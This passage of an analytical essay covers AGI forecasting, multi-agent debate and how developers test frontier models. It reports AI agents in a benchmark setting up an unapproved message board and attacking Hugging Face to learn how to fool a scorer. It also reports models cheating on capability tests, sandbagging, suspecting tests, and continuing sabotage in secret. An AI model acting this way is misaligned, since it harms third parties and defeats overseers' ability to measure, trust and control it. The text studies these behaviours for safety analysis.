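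It is also unfair to compare a debate, which uses more computation, with one answer from one agent, as many studies do. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a group beat a single answer. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could also answer several times. In one of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, the gain came from asking five times, and discussion reduced it. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, a majority vote among five agents before any discussion was right 74.7% of the time, and a debate among the same five agents was right 71.5% of the time.

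Discussion can lower accuracy because agents also talk one another out of correct answers. Let a be the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in a round of discussion, and b the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that discussion helps only when the agents' starting accuracy is below

a / (a + b)

If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 60% improve to 66% after one round, while agents that start at 90% fall to 84%. Discussion may therefore help strong models less than weak ones, and Tran and Kiela cite an earlier study that found this pattern. But a and b are fixed in the formula, and a stronger model may be harder to talk out of a correct answer.

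Some results favour groups. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) bases the claim in its title mainly on tests of Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, on 1,000 exam questions. *WybeCoder* (2026), which concerns programs that come with proofs of correctness, compares agents that work through a problem in sequence with a group that splits it into smaller goals. The group did much better with Gemini 3 but worse with GPT-5 and two Claude models. Anecdotal evidence suggests that the group kept improving its work on larger sorting programs over hundreds of requests.

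These experiments only partly test the patchwork hypothesis. Many of them give the same question to copies of one model, and discussion can't add information that every copy already has. Tomašev and colleagues have in mind agents with different tools and knowledge, which should have more to offer one another. But agents must also recognise what the others need to know. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, agents that each saw only part of the evidence scored below chance on four-choice questions after a debate.

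### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents formed inside OpenAI without anyone planning it. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. The ExploitGym paper says that 30% to 40% of the target programs may be impossible to attack in the way the instructions require. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

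*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, describes what happened next. On 8 July one agent set up a message board that nobody at OpenAI had approved, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

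The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. They had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so submitting the answers would have been enough.

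METR found that the agents delegated work on a large scale. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to that agent. Some agents recruited others that had little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but give the other agents useful information. An agent working alone could not learn from such an experiment, because its run would be over. METR also saw a few trades, in which one agent offered to watch over another's files in return for the same service.

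The agents also dealt with some of the problems of working in a large group. By 10 July the list of messages had become so long that one agent created a personal mailbox, and others did the same. The agents used "HOLD" and "VETO" to stop one another from interfering with shared work. After one agent mistakenly posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

These conventions often failed. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another found its files overwritten even though it had told the others to leave them alone.

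METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. But by 13 July the group still had no general way to fool the scorer, and METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction. The record was too long for people to read in full, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. METR warns that the model may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

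The incident is therefore better evidence that agents will organise themselves than that organising makes them much more capable. The agents may not have organised entirely on their own, since one researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations. The group was also not a patchwork AGI, because nearly all its members were copies of one model working on one narrow problem.

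OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI says the break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate an ExploitGym run, and on 20 July they found evidence connecting the run to the attack. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

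Agents in training had been leaving notes for one another since May, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this activity around 26 May. On 27 June, staff following up another alert found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI says that in early July its incident response leaders didn't realise that the board existed or that the messages mattered. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these early signs could have led to a faster response.

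The delay supports Tomašev and colleagues' concern that people might not recognise a capable network when it forms. Almost all the messages were on OpenAI's own systems, and several employees had seen part of the activity. In a network of agents from many companies, no single company would have all the messages.

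## Whether AGI itself could arrive unplanned

Nobody is likely to build AGI without aiming at it. But a developer aiming at AGI could reach it years earlier than planned, or reach it without noticing. A customer could also complete it by adding a part the developer had left out. The odds of each depend partly on whether AI improves steadily or in jumps.

### Building it by mistake

Developers scale up general training without knowing which abilities will result, so a model meant as a better coding assistant could in principle turn out to match people at most cognitive work. A common objection is that anyone who knows enough to build AGI by mistake could build it on purpose. They would also want to, because a system that can do most office work is worth far more than a coding assistant.

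This is a good answer when applied to outsiders. The first AGI will probably need a very expensive training run, and the few companies that can pay for one openly aim to build AGI. Algorithms improve about 3-fold a year, so the cost of training a model to a given ability falls tenfold in about two years, and smaller companies eventually catch up. But a richer developer would probably have built AGI by then. An advertising firm or a university laboratory could build it first only by finding a method that everyone else had missed.

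The answer is weaker for the leading developers, because they can want AGI and still be wrong about when they will get it. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, show how this can happen. Physicists had spent decades looking for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, and the record had risen by about 0.4 degrees a year. They thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin. As Grace recounts in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), a new kind of material reached about 30 kelvin in 1986, and a related one passed 90 the next year. Physicists had wanted an improvement, but nobody had planned for one so large. A developer that expects AGI in 2032 and gets it from a 2028 model would be similarly unprepared, with safeguards designed for a weaker system.

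### Completing it without a plan

Clerk, the imagined office system, forgets each job when it ends. Suppose a customer who wants to save time on invoices connects Clerk to a good memory store, and Clerk starts to improve from one job to the next. If the definition of AGI counts tools as part of the system, the customer may have completed AGI without intending to.

One part that takes few resources to build could make this much difference because AI's skills are uneven. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that a machine has to reach a minimum level in every skill a job needs before it can replace a person. By the time its weakest skill is good enough, the others may be far better than a person's. For example, when self-driving cars are safe enough to go everywhere, they may be much better than people at noticing bicycles.

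The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic followed this pattern. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the ocean liner that held the Atlantic crossing record in 1909. Planes kept getting faster, but this didn't affect the crossing record because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed. The first plane to do so, in 1919, crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

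But a new technology rarely has to replace a person all at once. Before Clerk had a memory, a company could get much of its benefit by having an employee brief it each morning. Developers also know that customers want memory, and OpenAI has built memory features for its models. A customer could complete AGI only if the missing part were cheap and the developer had overlooked it. Clerk also makes poor choices about what to research, and no existing add-on fixes that. A network of specialised agents might supply several missing skills together, though there is little evidence that groups of agents can do much more than their best member.

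### Crossing the line unnoticed

A test may not distinguish a system slightly below AGI from one slightly above it. Suppose a definition requires expert performance on 90% of office tasks, and a developer tests a random sample of 100. A system that has mastered 88% of the tasks will pass about a third of the time, and one that has mastered 92% will fail almost a fifth of the time. A larger sample would reduce these errors, but there is no agreed list of tasks to sample from.

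Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, contrast AGI with the atomic bomb in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). The Manhattan Project's scientists knew they had succeeded when the bomb exploded, but Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI will have no such moment. They argue that AGI matters because of its effect on the world, which depends on how people use it, so people can reliably call a system AGI only in retrospect.

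They also conclude that failing to notice AGI's arrival would matter little, because no particular level of ability has sudden consequences. That argument is persuasive for the label "AGI" but less so for some abilities that might come with it. They accept that AI might learn to improve itself without limit, that this could have sudden effects, and that the world needs early warning of it. A developer could miss the start of that process as easily as it could miss AGI.

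The developer might also use the system before recognizing that it was AGI. Anthropic's staff already work with models the company has not released. A model that reached AGI late in training could be designing experiments for its successor while the evaluation team was still preparing to test it.

Expensive training runs attract attention, which should make AGI less likely to go completely unnoticed. Developers test their models, and outside organisations such as METR examine some of them. But people can see part of what is happening without understanding it, as OpenAI's staff did with the agents' message board.

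### Whether near misses would come first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has made the best-known argument that AGI will not come as a surprise. He argues that a slightly worse version of AGI would be easier to build and almost as useful, so he expects it to be built first and to have changed the world by the time AGI arrives. His testable version of this claim is that he expects the world economy to double in some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, which would be fast enough for people to notice.

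Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, expects nearly the opposite. He thinks ordinary growth will continue until a system suddenly overtakes everyone. The dispute goes back at least to 2008, when he debated the economist Robin Hanson. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson thought the AI revolution would be gradual, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

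If Christiano is right, a developer is unlikely to be greatly surprised by AGI but more likely to miss exactly when it arrives, because the last system that falls short of AGI will look almost the same as the first that reaches it. If Yudkowsky is right, AGI would be hard to overlook but could arrive without warning. Some kind of accident remains plausible under either view.

Gradual progress can also leave little time to react. Tom Davidson's model predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. If the share of jobs AI can do rose at a constant rate, it would grow by about 13 percentage points between tests six months apart.

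### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. The researchers collected 38 trends, such as the tallest building, the longest bridge and the power of explosives. At each new data point, they worked out how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was:

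size of jump = (actual progress ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last data point

Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and is now 800. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken 100 years instead of five, so this is a jump of 95 years. The researchers counted jumps of at least 10 years and judged separately whether each one was clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the trend.

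| Jumps counted | Number found | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 |
| 10 years or more, clearly off trend | 20 | 16 |
| 100 years or more, clearly off trend | 14 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 jumps in the last row, because some events affected more than one trend. The events include the first transatlantic telegraph, the first intercontinental missile and the first nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. An early atomic bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

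These figures probably overstate how often technologies jump, since the researchers chose trends where they suspected a jump. The size of a jump also depends on the curve they fitted. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. That puts it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, which fits the earlier growth in warships better.

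On average, a trend had a clear jump of 100 years or more of progress about once every 1,000 years. At that rate, a measure of AI would have a 1% chance of one in the next decade. But such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points. If AI sets two new records a year, or 20 in a decade, the chance of at least one such jump rises to about 25%. The yearly rate includes long periods in which little happened, so neither figure is a good guide to AI.

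Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress is a larger problem, because AI is already improving so quickly. Epoch AI's capability index rises by about 15 points a year. To count as even a 10-year jump, a new model would have to beat the previous record by about 150 points, more than three times the total rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. Claude Mythos Preview's seven-month lead over the trend in cybersecurity would not count as a jump in this study.

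The study included two measures of AI, chess ratings and image recognition, and found no jump of 10 years in either. Progress in chess was so smooth that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stood out. These results make enormous leaps seem less likely, but if AGI arrived even four years early, someone expecting it in 2031 would have almost no time to prepare.

### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

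An average can rise smoothly even when everything in it changes suddenly. If AI mastered each of 100 skills overnight, on dates spread evenly over ten years, an index counting the skills mastered would rise by a steady 10 points a year. If AGI were defined as mastering all 100, it would also arrive overnight, when the index moved from 99 to 100.

The historical record shows a similar contrast. Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in product features, such as ship size, and only 0.7 in other measures. Features also jumped more than measures of overall performance did. The first transatlantic telegraph, for example, took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was much faster than a ship, which took over a week, but ships were still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

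People may notice jumps in features more easily and suggest them to researchers more often. If the pattern is real, it is a reason to expect surprises more in particular abilities, such as attacking software, than in general ability, which developers work hardest to improve and measure most often.

Some jumps are also predictable. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it starts at around 7,000 knots. The first one to cross therefore had to break the speed record for the crossing by a wide margin. Grace argues that anyone who had watched rockets getting faster could have predicted this, though not from earlier crossing speeds alone.

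She also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. She warns that this was a quick observation. If the pattern holds for AI, a sudden improvement that falls short of AGI could mean that faster progress is coming.

### The sharp left turn

General ability could jump only if many skills improved together, which would require a common cause. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, predicts something like this, which he calls a "sharp left turn". After it, AI systems would work very well in areas far beyond those they were trained in, much as humans can reshape the world in ways chimpanzees can't. He thinks the methods that had kept a system's behaviour in line with its developers' wishes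 would predictably fail at the same point.

Arguments for the turn often rely on an analogy with human evolution. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* explains that evolution changed human genes slowly but produced brains that learn quickly, and human abilities then grew far faster than evolution alone could have improved them. In the same way, training might produce a system that learns much faster than the training program can improve it.

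Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that the human jump had causes specific to evolution. When an animal dies, nearly everything it has learned is lost. Culture allowed people to pass on some of what they learned. Suppose each generation discovers 100 useful techniques and can pass on only one. If language lets the next generation keep 50, knowledge will build up 50 times as fast even if brains stay the same. Pope sees no waste on this scale in AI training, so he expects no comparable jump.

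Today's models may have a version of this waste, though, because they keep so little of what they learn during use. If developers found a reliable way for millions of copies of a model to keep and share what they learn, progress could speed up abruptly for the reason Pope gives. The speedup need not surprise developers, since they are working on memory and could see the effects of each improvement.

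*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* notes that Pope argues only that human history supports neither side, not that it supports his own. If he is right, forecasters lose one reason to expect a jump but don't gain a reason to rule one out.

AI Impacts makes a different objection to the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution did not select our ancestors for science or engineering, so the sudden appearance of those skills is weak evidence of how fast they can improve when someone is trying to improve them. A developer trying to build a useful system would probably produce one with weaker versions of human skills before producing one that matched people.

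Another possible common cause is a single simple idea behind all intelligence, which someone might discover. But inventors have discovered many simple ideas, and few caused large jumps. If deep learning is already that idea, the remaining work is mostly adding computing power, which developers have done in steps.

The debate continues because both sides can explain the progress so far. A comment on *Sharp left turn discourse* takes the fairly smooth growth of AI's abilities as a reason for optimism, with the caveat that AI improving itself could undermine this argument. The other side correctly replies that the absence of a sharp turn so far doesn't rule out a later one. But each new generation of models that improves at about the expected rate should make a forecaster slightly less confident that the next one will be different.

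### Learned optimisation

Training might also produce a system that pursues a goal nobody gave it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues describe this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call something an optimiser if it searches through possible plans or actions for ones that score well by some internal standard. Training is an optimiser because it searches for parameters that give a low loss or a high reward, but most of the systems it produces need not be optimisers. For example, a spam filter can recognise suspicious words without considering any plans.

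On some tasks, however, searching is the simplest way to do well. A network that has to solve the same ten mazes could memorise the routes, but one that faces billions of different mazes would do better to learn a general method for comparing routes. It would then be an optimiser trained by another optimiser, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser.

A network could learn a different goal from the one its developer used to train it. Training rewards behaviour, so two goals that lead to the same behaviour on every training task earn the same reward, and the developer can't tell which one the network has learned. For example, if the exit in every training maze was a green square, a network that learned to reach the green square would look just like one that learned to reach the exit.

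Researchers have found evidence for parts of this argument. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, without the search that the program normally runs. They found that the network represented future moves internally, and they could often predict the best move two turns ahead from its activity. However, the network had been trained to imitate the results of a search. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often still ran to the end instead of going to the coin.

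Neither experiment shows a general system with a stable goal of its own. One found planning within a single game, and the other found a mistaken goal that may have been just a habit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did pursue an unintended aim for several days, but OpenAI had trained them to complete long tasks, so their persistence was intended.

Learned optimisation is therefore a reason to think developers could build AGI with unintended aims. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could build AGI unintentionally, or when, because a system can search for plans and still be poor at most cognitive work.

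### The effect on forecasts

If AGI can arrive unplanned, forecasters should be less certain about its date, but they don't need to move their median very far. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 10 years, with an 80% chance that the wait will be between 5 and 20 years. If the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, the chance of AGI within four years is about 4.5%.

Now suppose the forecaster decides there is a 10% chance that AGI will arrive unexpectedly within four years, and otherwise keeps the same forecast. The total chance within four years becomes

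0.1 + 0.9 × 0.045 = 0.14

That is about three times as high as before, while the median moves only about nine months earlier. A government that plans only around the median would hardly change its plans, but one that needs to be ready for early AGI would have much more reason to hurry.

Surprises can also delay AGI. If developers can't choose which abilities they get, an essential one might take much longer than expected. If this uncertainty is as large as the forecaster's original uncertainty and independent of it, the 80% range for the wait widens from 5–20 years to about 4–27 years, and the median stays at 10.

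If AGI arrived unnoticed, forecasts would have a further source of error, because the recorded date would be later than the date AGI first existed. A forecast of when AGI will be publicly announced, or when experts will agree that it exists, could be correct and still give too late a date for anyone who needed to act when the system first ran.

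## How developers find out what their models can do

Outsiders usually learn what a new model can do from the company that made it, and the company finds out by testing. OpenAI and Anthropic test their strongest models against capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that the developer has said will trigger added safeguards. Testing works fairly well for cyberattacks, because a successful attack proves that the model can carry one out. It works much less well for the ability to automate AI research, which matters most to many AGI forecasts. By April 2026 Anthropic's newest model had passed nearly all of the company's tests of this ability, so Anthropic had to rely on staff opinions and trend lines.

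### From a threshold to a system card

A developer first writes down its capability thresholds. Anthropic's are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, weakened some commitments. One threshold covers models that could "significantly help" groups with some resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons far more damaging than COVID-19.

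The wording of a threshold can decide whether a model crosses it. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic admits that on a very literal reading of the threshold, this model and many others already provide significant help because they make users more productive in general. Anthropic says it meant the kind of help that constant access to a world-leading expert would provide. It judged the model to be below the threshold by that standard, and it will probably reword the policy.

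Developers then choose tests that stand in for the threshold. For biology, Anthropic had experts question the model at length, gave it automated tasks, and ran trials of how well people could plan with its help. The company compared the results with what people could achieve using the tools of 2023, when AI was much weaker.

The testers then try to get the model's best performance. They give it tools and a harness, study its failures, and rewrite their prompts to prevent them. They also test a version without the safeguards that make the normal model refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. Anthropic runs its automated biology tests on several versions saved during training and reports the highest score.

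Specialists write up the findings, colleagues comment on them, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. The evidence may show that the model has the ability, rule it out, or leave the question open. The developer publishes its reasoning in a system card, a report on the model's tests, abilities and risks.

### Why a failed test proves little

A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability. A model that completes a task without cheating can do it, but one that fails may still be able to do it with better instructions, more time or different tools.

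In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make a piece of code run faster. With the standard harness, Claude Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster, slightly below the 200 times that Anthropic treats as equal to eight hours of expert work. With an experimental harness, the same model made it 427 times faster, well above the 300 times that Anthropic treats as equal to 40 hours. Anthropic also found a bug that had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could normally work with at once, and had to repeat its tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

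A model can also score too high by cheating. Claude Mythos Preview cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In a task scored by running time, it moved the computation outside the timed part. In a forecasting task, it found the data used for scoring and trained on that data. Anthropic excluded these runs, but a score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the testers catch all such cases.

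Bayes' rule shows how much a failed test should reassure a developer. Suppose the developer gives a 20% chance that its model has a dangerous ability. The test misses the ability 30% of the time when it is there, and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it isn't. If the result is clean, the remaining chance that the model has the ability is

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.07

The table shows the same calculation for other starting estimates and for a worse test.

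| Chance before the test | After a clean result, if the test misses 30% | After a clean result, if the test misses 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 14% |
| 50% | 24% | 39% |
| 80% | 56% | 72% |

As models improve, the developer should start from a higher estimate, so the same clean result becomes less reassuring. A second clean result would reduce the 24% to 9% if the two tests were independent, but they often aren't, because the same poor harness or bug can make a model fail both.

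Whether 7% or 24% is low enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If leaving a dangerous ability unguarded would be ten times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, the developer should add them whenever the chance that the model has the ability is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The developer would then add safeguards at 24% but not at 7%.

The calculation becomes less certain if a model can recognise a test. The model might do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and the test would then miss the ability more often. In a test of behaviour, it might act more carefully than it would in ordinary use. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, note that Anthropic found signs that Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test without saying so in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests.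 These signs were most common in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with little supervision.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour, and those tests measured how models behave more than what they can do. But a developer can't assume that the miss rate it measured on earlier models still applies. Developers can make tests more realistic, compare the results with everyday use, and look inside the network for signs that a model is failing deliberately.

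How a test begins can also affect what it reveals. Claude Mythos Preview didn't sabotage the ordinary research tasks that the AI Security Institute gave it, so testers who used only those tasks would have found no sabotage. But Verma and Tkeshelashvili report that when a test began with a record in which sabotage was already under way, the model continued it twice as often as its predecessors did, and mostly in secret.

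### The automation of AI research

Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it could dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic counts only the part of a speed-up that AI causes, because hiring more people or buying more chips would also speed up progress but wouldn't create a feedback loop.

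Anthropic had previously used a set of research tasks to rule out a model's ability to automate research. A model that couldn't train a small network efficiently, for example, probably couldn't automate research. Claude Mythos Preview passed every threshold that Anthropic equated with up to eight hours of expert work, and two of the three it equated with 40 hours. The tasks could therefore no longer rule the ability out. Passing them doesn't prove that a model can automate research either, because they have clear goals and automatic scores.

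An outside group ran a test closer to real research, using an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five main insights. Claude Mythos Preview rediscovered four of them, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that this work would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. Mythos Preview had too little time to run many experiments, so it might have done better with more time. But the problem was unusually easy to check, and the model showed poor judgement about which of its own ideas were good.

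Anthropic also asked its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Of 18 people, one thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its harness. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't do so this time.

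Such a small survey can't settle much. If the 18 were a random sample, one positive answer would be compatible with anywhere from almost none to about 27% of staff holding that view. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised an earlier survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

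Anthropic then looked for acceleration in its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fitted one straight line to its best models' scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, and calculated

slope ratio = points gained per year after the date / points gained per year before it

A model series that went from gaining 10 points a year to gaining 20 would have a ratio of 2. Anthropic tried three dates and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The range is wide because each line is fitted to only a few models, and because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Claude Mythos Preview precisely.

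Progress had clearly sped up, then, and perhaps by more than the policy's example of a doubling. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that AI had not caused a doubling, and gave four reasons:

- In interviews, the people responsible for the main advances said they had made them without significant help from AI.
- The index reflects work done by earlier models, so it can't show how much Claude Mythos Preview will speed up the development of later ones.
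- Greater productivity doesn't translate fully into faster progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.
- Several early reports of major discoveries by the model turned out to be exaggerated. In some cases it had reliably carried out a person's plan.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic withheld the details, so outsiders can't check them. The point about earlier models is correct but not reassuring, because if a model's effect on research is visible only in its successors, developers can detect a crossing from the slope only after the feedback loop has begun.

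Anthropic still regards the slope as a good way to rule out acceleration, since steady progress would suggest that AI isn't speeding up research much. This inference is also uncertain, because if new ideas were becoming harder to find, AI could be doing a growing share of the work while the overall pace stayed the same.

Anthropic put numbers on the productivity argument. Its technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI at all. Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, and a 40-fold gain is needed for a doubling, the power is

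log 2 / log 40 = 0.19

A fourfold gain would then make progress about 1.3 times as fast (4^0.19). The estimate depends heavily on whether people can judge their own productivity.

Anthropic based its decision mainly on everyday experience with the model. The Responsible Scaling Officer judged, after talking to employees and watching their work, that the model was not close to replacing them. Anthropic published some of the model's mistakes. When asked whether a program needed a certain line of code, the model gave two confident explanations that contradicted each other, although one quick test would have answered the question. In another case, it ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating the same code to get a lucky measurement.

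These are serious weaknesses in a researcher, and daily use covers far more situations than a test can. But the examples don't show how much faster a team works when people catch the mistakes. Anthropic said it was less confident in this decision than in the same decision about any earlier model.

### METR's productivity trial

The best reason to doubt self-reports of how much time AI saves is METR's 2025 trial. METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had cut their time by 20%.

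For every 100 minutes a task would have taken without AI, the study's participants thought they had spent about 80 minutes with AI but had actually spent 119, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (119 / 80). If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same factor, their reported fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold.

The 19% figure is weak evidence about AI in late 2026, because the programmers used tools from early 2025 and already knew their projects so well that AI had less to add. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) points to newer data on how much AI speeds up programmers. METR's later estimate of the speedup, 1.04-fold to 1.2-fold, is probably too low. Better tools have also made the experiment harder to run, since it requires people to work without them.

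Counting output avoids asking people how productive they feel, but it can overstate the gains from AI. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as they had before AI. In July, METR published a calculation by Thomas Kwa that, on standard economic assumptions, this increase implies coding agents alone more than double an individual researcher's productivity. An eightfold increase in code is probably worth less than an eightfold increase in research, because people use AI to write code they wouldn't have thought worth writing before.

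### The research automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure how much of its research is done by AI. Its index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI has no part in a task, to level 5, where AI works with no human involved. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading" the work, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

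Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its July records and staff messages and grouped them into 542 categories, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels.

For August, the index put 26% of the work at level 4, meaning Claude led it, and none at level 5. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1% in February, and Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% for March. By either figure, nearly all of the increase came within half a year.

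Part of that jump may come from Anthropic's choice of cutoff. A task counts as led by AI only at level 4, so many tasks just below that level can reach it at around the same time. If the only change was that a quarter of the tasks moved from level 3 to level 4, the average rose by just a quarter of a level. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same kind of effect in benchmarks that gave no credit for partly correct answers.

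Another problem is that Anthropic's own model assigns the levels. If Claude led 20% of the work and the grader mistakenly counted 8% of the rest as led by Claude, the index would be about 26%. A constant error would barely distort the trend, but the error may change when Anthropic replaces the grader with a newer model. Human graders could check a random sample of the tasks.

Even a perfect index would measure who does the research, not how fast it gets done. If AI completed 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Collaboration on the other tasks would increase this speedup, while waiting for computing power would reduce it. The index is therefore better evidence that people are handing research over to AI than that research has doubled in speed.

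### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

Later estimates came closer to the doubling that the policy gives as an example. According to thezvi, Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR's November estimate of 1.9 times in total implies about 1.7 times from AI alone.

Staff reported a 12-fold productivity gain in October. Raising that figure to the power of 0.19, the exponent from Anthropic's April estimate, gives a 1.6-fold speed-up, which is close to METR's result. The agreement may be a coincidence, because METR gives the staff's answers little weight.

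Whether this crosses the threshold depends partly on how strictly one reads the policy. AI has not quite caused a doubling on METR's central estimate, but the policy gives doubling only as an example of "dramatic acceleration". thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold already.

The measurements are too uncertain to decide between these readings, and a threshold gives little warning if people cannot agree whether a company has crossed it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's figure for the total speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. The 1.4 figure would fit the suggestion that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors.

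### OpenAI's "Critical" decision

The cybersecurity ability that OpenAI tested in GPT-6 Astra was easier to judge. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, has two levels, High and Critical. The version published in 2025 rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can, roughly, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution.

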